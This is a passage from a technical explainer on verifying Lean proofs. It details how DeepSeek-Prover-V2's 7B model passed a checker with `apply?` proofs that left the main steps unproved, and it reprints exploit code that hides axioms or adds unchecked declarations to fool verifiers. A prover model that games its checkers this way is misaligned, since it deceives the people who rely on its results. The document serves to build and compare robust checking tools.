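  unless (← getEnv).contains `target do
    throwError "target is missing"
  for a in (← collectAxioms `target) do
    unless [``propext, ``Classical.choice, ``Quot.sound].contains a do
      throwError "target depends on {a}"
```

The existence check comes first because Lean can't list the axioms of a missing theorem. The prover must not be able to edit either kind of test, since it could then change the expected list of axioms.

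### Finding the gap

A listing that contains `sorryAx` shows that the theorem's proof has a gap, but not where the gap is. In a project with hundreds of lemmas, finding it by hand means running the command on each lemma that the theorem uses, then on each lemma that those use.

The `#print dependents` command in Batteries, a library of extensions to Lean, automates this. The user names the axioms to avoid, and the command prints every theorem in the file that depends on one of them, along with the directly cited theorems through which the dependency arises. For `sorryAx` in the two-theorem file, it should list `main_result` as depending on the axiom through `helper`. The command covers only theorems in the current file, so if the dependency comes through an imported lemma, the user has to repeat the search in that lemma's file.

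Another approach is to follow the same dependencies as `collectAxioms` but record only the declarations whose own terms contain `sorryAx`. Lean users have written short programs that do this. These programs list the places that need a proof and omit theorems that only depend on them.

The listing can also show whether a proof depends on a particular theorem. Mayorov (2026), in *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference*, wanted to check that computer-generated proofs did not use a certain theorem, and tried replacing it with an axiom so that any use would appear in the listing. But Lean handled the variables in the axiom's statement differently, so a proof that had applied the theorem now had an extra goal. Robin Arnez traced the difference to a step that ran too late in the elaboration of axioms and submitted a fix.

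### Names and sessions

`#print axioms` lists the axioms only for the declaration named after it. If a problem requires three theorems, the checker has to run it on each one. Checking only the last theorem in a file works if that theorem uses everything else, which is a risky assumption about a model-written file. A checker can instead run `collectAxioms` on every declaration in the file, but it will then also flag placeholders in abandoned lemmas that the target does not use.

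`#print axioms` also has to come after the theorem, so Lean has already run the submission's code by the time it reaches the command. That code can change how Lean handles later commands, and Niels Voss pointed out in Rute's thread that even `#print axioms` can be modified. A submission could make it print a clean list for every theorem.

Moving the command to a separate file prevents an `#exit` in the submission from skipping it, but does not fully solve this problem. When the new file imports the submission, it also imports the submission's syntax and macros, just as `Main.lean` imported `finish_algebra`. The small program above has the same weakness. Mario Carneiro also warned in the thread that a file can contain `initialize` blocks, whose code runs when another file imports it.

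Lean 4.20, released three weeks after Carneiro's warning, lets programs load an environment without executing arbitrary code, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0 (2025-06-02)* (2025). A checker can therefore read the stored declarations from a separate program without running the submission's code. Later release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe a malicious metaprogram in the same process as "already known to be unsafe", so an axiom listing produced inside the submission's own session is good evidence only if the author was not trying to defeat it.

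### Files that use the module system

Lean's optional module system limits what one file makes available to others. Since version 4.20, a module has not received the proofs of theorems in the modules it imports. This avoids loading a lot of data that most files never need, but `collectAxioms` does need the proofs.

An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference warned that `#print axioms` did not work in a module. In February 2026, Arnez explained why in Mayorov's thread. A theorem imported without its proof has a name and a statement but no value, so Lean stores it as an axiom. The command stopped with an error inside modules; otherwise it would have reported every such theorem and many definitions as axioms.

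The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.32 no longer contains the warning. Anyone on an older version can use the manual's earlier workaround, which is to import the module into a new non-module file and run the command there. This works because a non-module file still receives the proofs.

This limitation should not lead to false acceptances, because an error is easy to distinguish from a clean list. But a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` could still accept a bad proof, since the error message does not contain that word.

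### An axiom hidden behind the compiler

Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, found a way to use an axiom that the listing does not show. The attribute `@[csimp]` marks a theorem stating that two functions are equal, and Lean's compiler then replaces one function with the other, usually because the replacement is faster. Wieser's example works like this:

```lean
axiom cheating : False

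def one : Nat := 1
def bad_one : Nat := 2

@[csimp] theorem oops : one = bad_one := False.elim cheating

theorem ohno : one = 2 := by
  native_decide
```

The theorem `ohno` is false, since `one` is 1. `native_decide` uses the compiler to evaluate the claim. Because of `oops`, the compiler replaces `one` with `bad_one`, so the claim becomes 2 = 2 and evaluates to true. The listing for `ohno` contained `Lean.ofReduceBool`, one of the axioms for trusting the compiler, but not `cheating`.

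The omission occurs because the algorithm follows constants in types and values, and the proof of `ohno` does not mention `oops`. The compiler used `oops` while generating code, which left no trace in the proof term. A `sorry` as the proof of `oops` would be hidden in the same way.

Kim Morrison suggested forbidding nonstandard axioms in theorems with the `csimp` attribute. Wieser thought a warning would be enough, because authors sometimes have good reason to leave such a theorem unproved temporarily. Morrison agreed, but wanted the check to treat `sorryAx` as a standard axiom. Wieser objected that a theorem could then appear free of `sorry` when the `sorry` was only hidden behind `csimp`. Morrison conceded the point for projects that allow `sorry` in their main version, and Wieser filed an issue with Lean's developers.

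The three-axiom allowlist still rejects `ohno`, because `ohno` depends on `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which is not on the list. The trick works only against a checker that permits compiled calculations or one that searches for `sorryAx`. Permitting compiled calculations requires trusting the compiler and every `csimp` theorem in the submission.

### The empty list of May 2025

A more serious failure emerged in May 2025, when users were investigating invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser (2025) proposed adding an option to Lean's replay tool to reject nonstandard axioms. The developer GasStationManager replied that their checking tool, SafeVerify, already did this. Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify used `collectAxioms`, which was unreliable, as shown in a thread called "#print axioms does not report sorry". Zhu wrote that the function would return an empty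 list for the example in that thread.

The allowlist accepts a wrongly empty axiom list, because a proof that needs no axioms also produces an empty list.

Zhu explained the cause ten days later in Rute's thread. Lean 4.19 had changed asynchronous elaboration, which lets Lean continue with a file before it has finished checking earlier proofs. As a result, a name could be in the elaborator's environment but missing from the kernel's, which holds only what the kernel has accepted. `collectAxioms` silently ignored any such name. If an earlier error had kept a theorem out of the kernel's environment, `collectAxioms` could skip it and everything beneath it, including a `sorry`. According to Zhu, Lean change 8214 fixed this.

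The failure required an earlier error, and Zhu noted that the proof would not have passed the kernel anyway. A checker that required a build without errors should therefore have rejected it. Zhu worried that some future exploit might suppress the error message, and then nothing in the ordinary output would show that the empty list was wrong.

### The dispute over whether to trust the listing

These failures led to a disagreement about whether `#print axioms` belongs to Lean's trusted computing base, the code that has to be correct for an accepted theorem to be trustworthy. Rute argued in May 2025 that nobody had settled the question. Some users counted the command as part of the base and others saw it as a convenience, and a Mathlib maintainer had told Rute that it was not part of Lean's soundness guarantees. (Rute admitted to having been "very annoying" at the time, so the remark may have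 been a reaction to that.)

Rute thought a checker should not rely on `#print axioms` or `collectAxioms`, because they are user-interface code that may contain bugs, unless Lean's developers gave them the same status as the kernel. Rute knew of two cases in which `#print axioms` had printed a misleading answer, one with the missing `sorry` and one involving `native_decide`. Replaying the proof through the kernel would have exposed the problem in both cases, but a user who ran only `#print axioms` would have missed it. Rute proposed an official checker that traces axioms itself, and wanted any mistake in its list to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug.

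Carneiro thought it was a bad idea to discourage people from using `collectAxioms`. As far as Carneiro understood, the function was correct and gave the right axioms for any environment that the kernel would construct. It behaved strangely only on malformed environments, and the remedy was to rebuild the environment by replay before running the function, as SafeVerify already did. GasStationManager had also read the code and thought that recursively searching the terms was the right method. Carneiro added that the recent part dealing with the kernel's environment was unaudited, but saw no reason to distrust it.

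Rute and Carneiro disagree less than it seems, because Rute objected mainly to running the command in an unverified environment. Carneiro's condition rules out the empty list. It also rules out a false theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check, for which the search would find no suspicious axioms. It does not rule out the `csimp` gap, where the kernel accepts everything and the missing dependency is in the compiler.

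Carneiro's claim that the function was correct as written was slightly too generous, because developers had not yet fixed a bug that made it miss axioms used in the statements of other axioms. The bug was harmless for a checker with an allowlist. The function could miss an axiom only if it had already reported another whose statement depended on it, and the statements of the three permitted axioms don't depend on any others. But the bug mattered to anyone who searched the list for particular names. In Wieser's example from March 2025, the list contained `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not `Lean.trustCompiler`, although the proof relied entirely on trusting the compiler.

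Zhu suggested two ways for Lean to guarantee that the listing is correct. Lean's developers could move `collectAxioms` into the kernel. Alternatively, the replay tool could accept only the three standard axioms and require every other axiom to become an explicit assumption. A theorem C that depends on a custom axiom with statement A would then have to be restated as A → C, which the kernel would check. If the listing had missed an axiom, this check would fail, so nobody would have to trust the listing.

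The Lean Language Reference now ranks `#print axioms` as the second-weakest of four checks, above the editor's check marks and below replay and Comparator. It says the result is meaningful only if one trusts that the imported libraries were written honestly. In a training pipeline, one cannot assume this about a library file that the model wrote.

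## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass Lean's checks with unproved goals?

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. It came in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, reported that the larger model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn largely from school competitions, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which comes from a North American undergraduate competition. Within two days, Lean users had found at least three claimed proofs that left the main difficulty unproved. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the 7B model had written the other two for PutnamBench. (A 2026 audit, covered in a later section, found more.)

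DeepSeek routinely used placeholders in training the model. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, first broke each hard problem into intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A 7B prover then tried to prove these claims, and the team combined the results into complete proofs. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, so training reinforced any attempt the checker accepted.

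The team ran its experiments on Lean 4.9.0, which was then about ten months old. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started, Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model, explained that the previous model's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. The earlier checker sent each proof to the REPL and passed it if Lean issued no error and no `sorry` warning.

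### The proofs in the appendix

Ren and colleagues had presented the two PutnamBench proofs as evidence of an unexpected skill. The 7B model solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not when the 7B model wrote proofs directly, without first reasoning step by step. The paper attributed this to the smaller model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. One result in the paper was already odd, because with 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems without step-by-step reasoning but only 11 with it, although reasoning improved its scores on miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems.

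One of the two proofs was for problem A4 from 2005. The problem concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, reprint the model's answer, which ends with this calculation:

```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
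  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat (n) := by
    apply?
  _ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
```

The first and last lines convert numbers to cardinals and back. The middle line contains the whole problem, and its only proof is `apply?`. This library search closes a goal with `sorryAx` if it finds only partial matches. The proof never uses the assumption that the rows are orthogonal.

Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread on 1 May that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Pietro Monticone found the third case among the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published. The problem was to show that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The model stated the main step, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but used `apply?` in place of a proof.

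Tests showed that Lean 4.9.0 itself never produced the warning and that the REPL returned every message it received. Auguste Poiroux had first suspected a fault in the REPL. Thomas Zhu had suspected a limit on the number of messages, because `apply?` had printed hundreds of suggestions and might have pushed the warning off the end of the list. Both changed their minds after the tests.

### How Lean lost the error

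On 2 May, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines. Kim Morrison simplified them so that they no longer needed Mathlib:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 accepted this apparent proof of `False` without an error or a warning. The explanation involves universe levels and synthetic sorries, two features of Lean.

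Lean arranges types in a hierarchy of numbered universes to avoid paradoxes. Ordinary types such as the natural numbers belong to the universe `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. With `Type _`, Lean infers the level.

A synthetic sorry is a `sorryAx` term whose `synthetic` argument is true. Lean assumes the code that created it has already logged an error.

Zhu traced what happened to `f` on 4.9.0:

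1. Nothing in the theorem determines the level in `Type _`, so Lean turns it into a parameter called `u_1`.
2. `apply?` finds 23 partial matches for `False` and prints them as suggestions. It then calls an internal function, `admitGoal`, which closes the goal with a synthetic sorry, but no code logs an error.
3. Lean checks the universe levels and finds that `u_1` does not occur in the theorem's statement. This isn't allowed, so Lean raises an error.
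4. The error message contains the synthetic sorry, so Lean doesn't display it. Lean treats such a message as a consequence of an error that it has already reported.
5. The error still stops elaboration. Lean never reaches the step that sends the theorem to the kernel and adds it to the environment. The same step would have printed the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'".

Hiding follow-on errors makes sense when someone is writing a proof by hand, because one mistake can produce many messages. Eric Wieser suggested that `apply?` closes the goal with `sorry` for a similar reason, since users would otherwise see an annoying "unsolved goals" error while still working on that goal. `apply?` was faulty because it created a synthetic sorry without the error that is supposed to accompany it.

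To test this explanation, Zhu replaced `apply?` with an explicit `sorryAx` term. Lean again printed no error or warning when `synthetic` was set to true, but it reported the universe error when `synthetic` was set to false.

`apply?` was not enough by itself. The proof also had to contain an undetermined universe level. Monticone reported that `example : False := by apply?` produced the usual `sorry` warning on Lean 4.9.0. This helps explain why the model had not used `apply?` to solve everything, a question Jason Rute raised in Jiang's thread. In the PutnamBench proof, the undetermined level came from `Cardinal.toNat`, because Lean has cardinals at every universe level and nothing in the calculation fixes which level to use. In the miniF2F proof, the model had written `Type*`, which has the same effect.

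### What each check reported

Users tried the common checks on `f` or on DeepSeek's faulty proofs. The table gives the results on Lean 4.9.0, mostly from the threads by Zhu and Jiang.

| Check | Result on Lean 4.9.0 | Noticed a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (VS Code) | 0 errors, 0 warnings | No |
| REPL | No `sorry` warning | No |
| `lake build --wfail` | Exit code 0 | No |
| `lean4checker` | Exit code 0 | No |
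| `#print axioms` | "unknown constant" | Yes |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | "Declaration not found in submission" | Yes |
| SafeVerify | "not found in submission" | Yes |

`lean4checker` replays the declarations stored in a compiled file through the kernel. It would reject a stored theorem with an invalid proof, but `f` was not in the file. The build also missed the problem, because it shows the errors Lean reports while processing a file, and Lean had discarded the only relevant one.

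The last three checks look for a particular theorem by name. Listing axioms revealed the problem only because Lean had no theorem to list them for, and the output did not mention `sorryAx`. Rute therefore proposed in Jiang's thread that a theorem should pass only if `#print axioms` prints a list with no axioms other than the three standard ones. A script that searches for `sorryAx` and ignores other errors would have accepted all three of DeepSeek's faulty proofs.

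Rob Lewis developed the autograder to mark students' Lean homework against a teacher's reference file. Morrison suggested it as the standard solution and set up a demonstration on Lean 4.15.0. Lewis then adapted an older version to run on 4.9.0, changing only where it looked for files. The first test did not trigger the bug because its example contained `Type` instead of `Type _`, which left no universe level undetermined. Zhu noticed the mistake, and Morrison corrected it. The autograder then reported a missing declaration on 4.9.0 and "Proof contains sorry" on 4.15.0, where Lean does add the theorem.

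The result for `--wfail` applies to `f` and to the 2005 Putnam proof, which produced no warnings. The miniF2F proof produced several warnings about tactics that Lean never executed, so a build with `--wfail` should have failed. But many sound proofs in DeepSeek's collection also produced warnings about unused tactics or variables, so `--wfail` would not have been a useful way to find the faulty one.

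### Two fixes

The form of the bug in DeepSeek's proofs disappeared in Lean 4.13.0. Lean change 5402 moved the check for stray universe levels to a later stage and made Lean better at recovering from errors. Lean could then continue elaborating `f`, so it added the theorem to the environment and printed the `sorry` warning. Poiroux remarked that the discussion would never have happened if DeepSeek had used Lean 4.15.0.

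But `apply?` still created synthetic sorries without logging an error, so it could still hide other messages. On 3 May, Zhu found an example that worked on the current version of Lean:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

The keyword `partial` lets an author define a recursive function without proving that it terminates. Since `g` is not a function, Lean should have rejected the definition and warned about the `sorry`, but it printed neither an error nor a warning. Lean change 8231 fixed this variant, and Morrison announced on 5 May that the fix would arrive in version 4.20.0-rc3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say version 4.20.0 fixed the bug. That is correct for this variant, but the proofs they reprint would have triggered a warning from 4.13.0 onwards.

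Rechecking old proofs on a newer version of Lean can cause other problems. When a user called RexWang rechecked DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions on Lean 4.19.0, it rejected 73 of about 440, mostly because library theorems had been renamed since 4.9.0. Other users who ran the miniF2F proof on 4.19 hit the unrelated bug, described in the previous section, that made `#print axioms` return an empty list. For a while, Rute thought the model had exploited that bug, but it did not exist in the version DeepSeek used.

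### Who should have caught it?

Morrison called the problem a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. A soundness bug would let someone prove a false statement and then use it to prove others. Here, using `f` later produced the error "unknown identifier 'f'". Morrison still considered it a bad bug, because Lean had accepted a text that appeared to prove `False`, but argued that any AI pipeline or student autograder "should take responsibility" for checking that the theorem is in the environment.

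Rute replied in Zhu's thread that Lean needed to provide a robust, easy-to-use grading tool, because otherwise people would be too lazy to use one. Rute also asked what the right check would have been on Lean 4.9.0. Rute had expected it to be `lean4checker`, but `lean4checker` had passed the file.

The autograder Morrison recommended was only a partial answer. Lewis had designed it for students and had not expected to grade machine-written proofs with it. The version for Lean 4.9.0 depended on the file layout of a homework website, and Morrison advised people to upgrade to Lean 4.15.0 rather than use the adapted copy.

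Morrison was right that this was not a failure of the kernel, and DeepSeek could have avoided it by checking that each theorem existed. But Rute had good reason to think that other teams would make the same mistake. The file passed four common checks, and experienced Lean users needed two days and several wrong guesses to find out why. Developers later built dedicated checking tools, which the next section covers.

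On 5 May, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) advised DeepSeek, among other things, to recheck every benchmark proof with several methods, report any change in the scores and use a newer version of Lean for the next model. GasStationManager replied that a model trained by reinforcement learning will use any exploit it finds, because it gets the same reward as for a correct proof. An axiom listing would have caught this exploit but might not catch the next. GasStationManager therefore advised laboratories to use the safest available check during training, even if it is slower, instead of trying to fix the model after using most of the computing budget.

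### What DeepSeek corrected

The headline results changed very little. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported on 3 June that all 49 proofs DeepSeek submitted had passed SafeVerify. He also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two of the statements had small mistakes that made them much easier to prove. After DeepSeek's team received corrected versions, the score fell to 47 out of 657, a change unrelated to `apply?`. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a competing model, also gives the record as 47.

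InfoQ (2025) quoted early criticism from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, who said that discussion among Lean users suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and used an implicit `sorry`. This was true of the two proofs in the appendix but not of the 49 counted in the main score.

GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on all 439 published miniF2F solutions, and only the one with `apply?` failed. One other solution needed a computer with more memory. The faulty proof was in the validation set, which DeepSeek also used in training, so the 88.9% score on the test set did not change.

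DeepSeek's team did not take part in the public discussion, but it had revised its report by early August. According to GasStationManager's summary in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and states that this behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs. The thread does not establish how many of the 13 extra solutions were genuine.

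DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its published solutions and changed one entry in a results table from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. GasStationManager took this as evidence that the 671B model had used the bug too, since the table's title attributes the results to that model. This is less certain because Ren and colleagues explained in the original version of the table that they collected the validation results throughout the earlier training process, which relied on a 7B prover, and used the 671B model only on problems that remained unsolved. The table lists only two additional solutions from the 671B model, both in a different category from the changed entry.

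If the faulty proof did come from that earlier stage, it may also have affected later training. Ren and colleagues added successful attempts to the training data for the next version of the model, and this one had passed their checker.

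## What do separate checking tools catch that an axiom listing misses?

An axiom listing does not show whether a theorem states what the problem setter asked for. It also relies on an environment that the submission's own code helped build while running in the same process as the kernel.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) reprints a standard example in which a metaprogram adds a declaration called `false`, which claims to prove `False`, to the environment with kernel checking switched off. The kernel never checks this declaration, but an axiom listing does not expose it because it uses no forbidden axiom.

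Code running in the same process as the kernel can also exploit bugs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that a metaprogram could exploit only from inside that process. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Two months later, the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to show blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a faulty string-slicing function, not an error in the kernel's logic.

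A safer method is to let Lean compile the submission and save the result, then have a separate program recheck the saved declarations with the kernel, without running the submission's code. lean4checker, SafeVerify and Comparator all do this. AXLE's `verify_proof` skips this second check to save time but, unlike lean4checker, compares the submission with a trusted statement.

### lean4checker: replay without a target

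Lean saves a compiled file's declarations in an `.olean` file, and lean4checker replays them through the kernel in a fresh process. When an author defines a type by listing the ways to build its elements, Lean also generates declarations for building and using those elements. According to Lean's documentation, replay checks these declarations differently, by comparing the stored copies with newly generated ones.

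The tool has come with Lean as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0, according to Lean's *Deprecated* notice on the tool's old repository. The command `lake env leanchecker` checks a project's compiled files. With `--fresh` and a module's name, it also replays everything the module imports.

Replay rejects `false` because the kernel now has to check it. Replay still accepts `sorry`. When Lean compiled `helper` and `main_result`, the two-theorem example from the first section, the kernel accepted them, so it accepts them again during replay.

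lean4checker also can't notice a missing theorem, since it has no list of the theorems that should be there. This is how it came to pass the file behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's invalid proofs. A few days after that discovery, Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, asked a project on implications between algebraic laws about the same risk. The project claimed to have settled 10,657 implications as true and 586,925 as false by explicit theorems in Lean. Rute had no particular reason to suspect a problem, but wanted to know whether anyone had confirmed that all these theorems reached lean4checker, and that none of them used `sorryAx`.

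### AXLE: comparison without replay

AXLE is a cloud service from the company Axiom Math for checking and editing Lean proofs. Its `verify_proof` tool compares a candidate proof against a formal statement, a trusted challenge file that contains the theorem to be proved with `sorry` in place of its proof. The tool rejects the candidate if a required theorem is missing or has a different statement, if a declaration contains `sorry` or is marked `unsafe`, or if a proof uses an axiom other than the standard three.

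The earlier `finish_algebra` macro hid the use of an axiom. An example in an appendix to Xin and colleagues' paper also hides the declaration. Its macro `totally_safe_decl` expands to an axiom declaration, and the file uses it to declare `hello_world`, an axiom that states `False`. A custom tactic, `fake_simp`, then applies this axiom to prove the theorem `main`, which states that 1 = 2. The file compiles, and a search for declarations that start with `axiom` would find none, although the word does appear inside a string in the macro's definition. (A submission to the benchmark FormalQualBench avoided even that by joining `"ax"` and `"iom"`.) `verify_proof` rejects `main` because `hello_world` is not on its allowlist.

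An honest axiom listing would catch this example too, but not the next one in the appendix:

```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack

section
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
end
```

Lean interprets `sqrt` in the theorem as `hack.sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged. The theorem is therefore true and its proof has no gap, even though the theorem appears to claim that the square root of 4 is 4. `verify_proof` rejects the submission because it proves `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`, while the formal statement is √4 = 4.

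A user can exempt particular theorems from the ban on `sorry` with the `permitted_sorries` setting, for example to check that a main theorem follows from several lemmas before proving the lemmas. The exemption used to cover only an explicit `sorry`, so an error or forbidden axiom inside an exempt proof still made the check fail. Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026) records that since version 1.6.0, released on 29 July, the tool skips these proofs. This is faster, but the tool now misses any errors and forbidden axioms inside them.

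According to Axiom Math's *verify_proof* page, the tool still checks the statements of exempt theorems and silently ignores any name that isn't in the code. It is safest to include each exempt lemma in the formal statement so that the submission can't change it. Otherwise, a model might give the exempt name to a false claim, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and use it to prove the target.

Unlike `verify_proof`, AXLE's `check` tool compiles a file without comparing it with a formal statement. Since version 1.4.0, released on 1 July 2026, `check` has reported `sorry`, forbidden axioms and unsafe definitions as warnings instead of errors. Its `okay` field only shows whether the code compiles, so it can be `true` even when proofs contain `sorry`. To find these gaps, a script has to read the `failed_declarations` field, which lists declarations that use `sorry`, according to Axiom Math's documentation. The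 same release also reworded the message about `sorry`, which could break scripts that search for the old text.

`verify_proof` assumes that every declaration in the environment went through the kernel in the normal way, so it accepts `false`. Axiom Math calls this a known limitation, does not expect to fix it, and recommends other tools for untrusted code.

### SafeVerify: comparison and replay

GasStationManager's SafeVerify takes two compiled files. One is the challenge file, which SafeVerify calls the target and which normally contains `sorry`. The other is the submission. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, in Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

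1. Replay both files through the kernel.
2. For each declaration in the target, look for a declaration in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The kind distinguishes, for example, a theorem from a definition.
3. Check that definitions also have the same bodies, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
4. Collect the axioms behind the submission's theorems and definitions, and reject anything except the standard three.

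SafeVerify performs the last three steps on the replayed environments, where a metaprogram can no longer interfere. For a submission containing only the two-theorem example, it would report that `main_result` uses a disallowed axiom. If the submission stopped before `main_result`, the error would be "declaration not found in submission".

SafeVerify replays only the two files, not their imports. It still catches an ordinary `sorry` in an imported lemma, because it also searches imported declarations for axioms. But if a metaprogram in an imported file added `false` without a kernel check, SafeVerify would miss it.

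Definitions in imported files are a further risk. Suppose the target states `IsSpecial 7` and an imported project file defines `IsSpecial`. If the prover can edit the copy of that file that its submission uses, it could redefine `IsSpecial` so that every number is special. SafeVerify compares only the declarations in the target file, so it would accept the target and submitted statements as identical because both use the same name. It is therefore suitable only when the imports are trustworthy, as they are when the target and the submission import only an official copy of Mathlib.

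Someone also has to compile the submission before SafeVerify can read it, and any harmful code runs during compilation. Reservoir's page recommends compiling in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can change.

### Comparator: sandbox, export, comparison and replay

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote Comparator with feedback from the organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems. A short configuration file tells it what to check:

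```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["main_result"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

nanoda, in the last line, is an independent kernel for Lean written in Rust. It is optional, and the example in Lean's *Comparator* documentation leaves it off. The documentation lists these steps:

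1. Build the challenge file in a sandbox, where code can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files.
2. Convert the compiled challenge file to an export format, in a sandbox that cannot write to the project at all.
3. Build and export the submission in the same way.
4. Check that every declaration used in the challenge theorem's statement is the same in the submission.
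5. Check that the submission's proof of each listed theorem uses only permitted axioms.
6. Replay the submission's environment through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda if the user has enabled it.

Lean loads an `.olean` file directly into memory and follows the pointers in it, so someone could use a deliberately corrupted file to attack the program that reads it. Comparator exports the declarations for this reason. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify read `.olean` files.

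For example, a challenge file might state 4 = 5 under the name `main_result`, with `sorry` as its proof, and a submission might contain `helper` and `main_result`. The submission builds with a warning, and its statement matches the challenge. Comparator then traces `main_result` through `helper` to `sorryAx` and rejects the proof because `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom. The `sorry` in the challenge file doesn't affect the result, because Comparator takes only the statement from that file. In the `IsSpecial` example, step 4 would find that the two definitions differ.

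The guarantee holds only if the user can trust the challenge file, its imports and the project's build settings. The user must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, even to test it, because its code could have altered the challenge file. Sandboxes are sensible for any machine-written code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, describes putting Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the user's files.

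Comparator also can't check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which had Lean code. Xena counted about 38 of these whose code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of the 38 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but its Comparator challenge file states a corollary from the paper instead.

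### Five cases

The table gives the results expected from the tools' documentation for five faulty submissions. It assumes the three-axiom allowlist, no exempt theorems, and no attempt to manipulate the environment.

| Case | lean4checker | AXLE `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the target's own proof | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `sorry` in a helper lemma in the same file | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
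| `sorry` in an imported project file | Accepts | Rejects, because the import is unavailable | Rejects | Rejects |
| Target theorem missing | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Target's statement altered | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

AXLE's result for the imported file has a different cause from the others. By default, the service replaces a submission's imports with a standard header, usually just Mathlib. The proof then fails to compile because it cites a lemma that is no longer imported. A sound proof spread over several files would fail the same way, which Xin and colleagues list as a limitation.

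lean4checker accepts all five, although Lean's manual ranks it above the axiom listing. The ranking makes sense if each check adds to the ones before it. lean4checker is useful alongside an axiom listing and a check that the theorem exists, but it can't replace either.

The results would differ for the unchecked declaration `false`. lean4checker and Comparator reject it, and SafeVerify rejects it if the submitted file contains it, but `verify_proof` accepts it.

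### Running time

Xin and colleagues ran three of the tools on 1,000 random requests from AXLE's traffic, processing four at a time on one 16-processor machine. They left out lean4checker because it does not compare a proof with a separate statement.

| Tool | Median time per request | Requests per second | Finished within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
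| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

At these rates, 1,000 checks take about 40 minutes with `verify_proof`, 2.6 hours with SafeVerify and nearly 11 hours with Comparator. The paper also gives total times about four times as long, which seem to add up the times of the four parallel processes. DeepSeek's training produced 8,192 attempts per round. If these resembled AXLE's requests, the same machine would need about five hours to check one round with `verify_proof` and more than three and a half days with Comparator.

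SafeVerify and Comparator are slower mainly because they reload the imports for every request and replay the environment. A laboratory can spread the work over more machines, but very large proofs also need a lot of memory. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile the 13-million-line Fermat proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

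The faster tool, `verify_proof`, gave the same verdicts as Comparator on all 938 requests that Comparator finished. This is limited evidence of safety because both tools rejected 880 of them, and only the 58 that `verify_proof` accepted could have revealed a bad proof that it let through. Finding none in 58 is consistent with up to about 5% of accepted proofs being bad. The requests also came from Axiom Math and its users, who had little reason to attack the service, whereas a model in reinforcement learning gets a reward for anything that passes.

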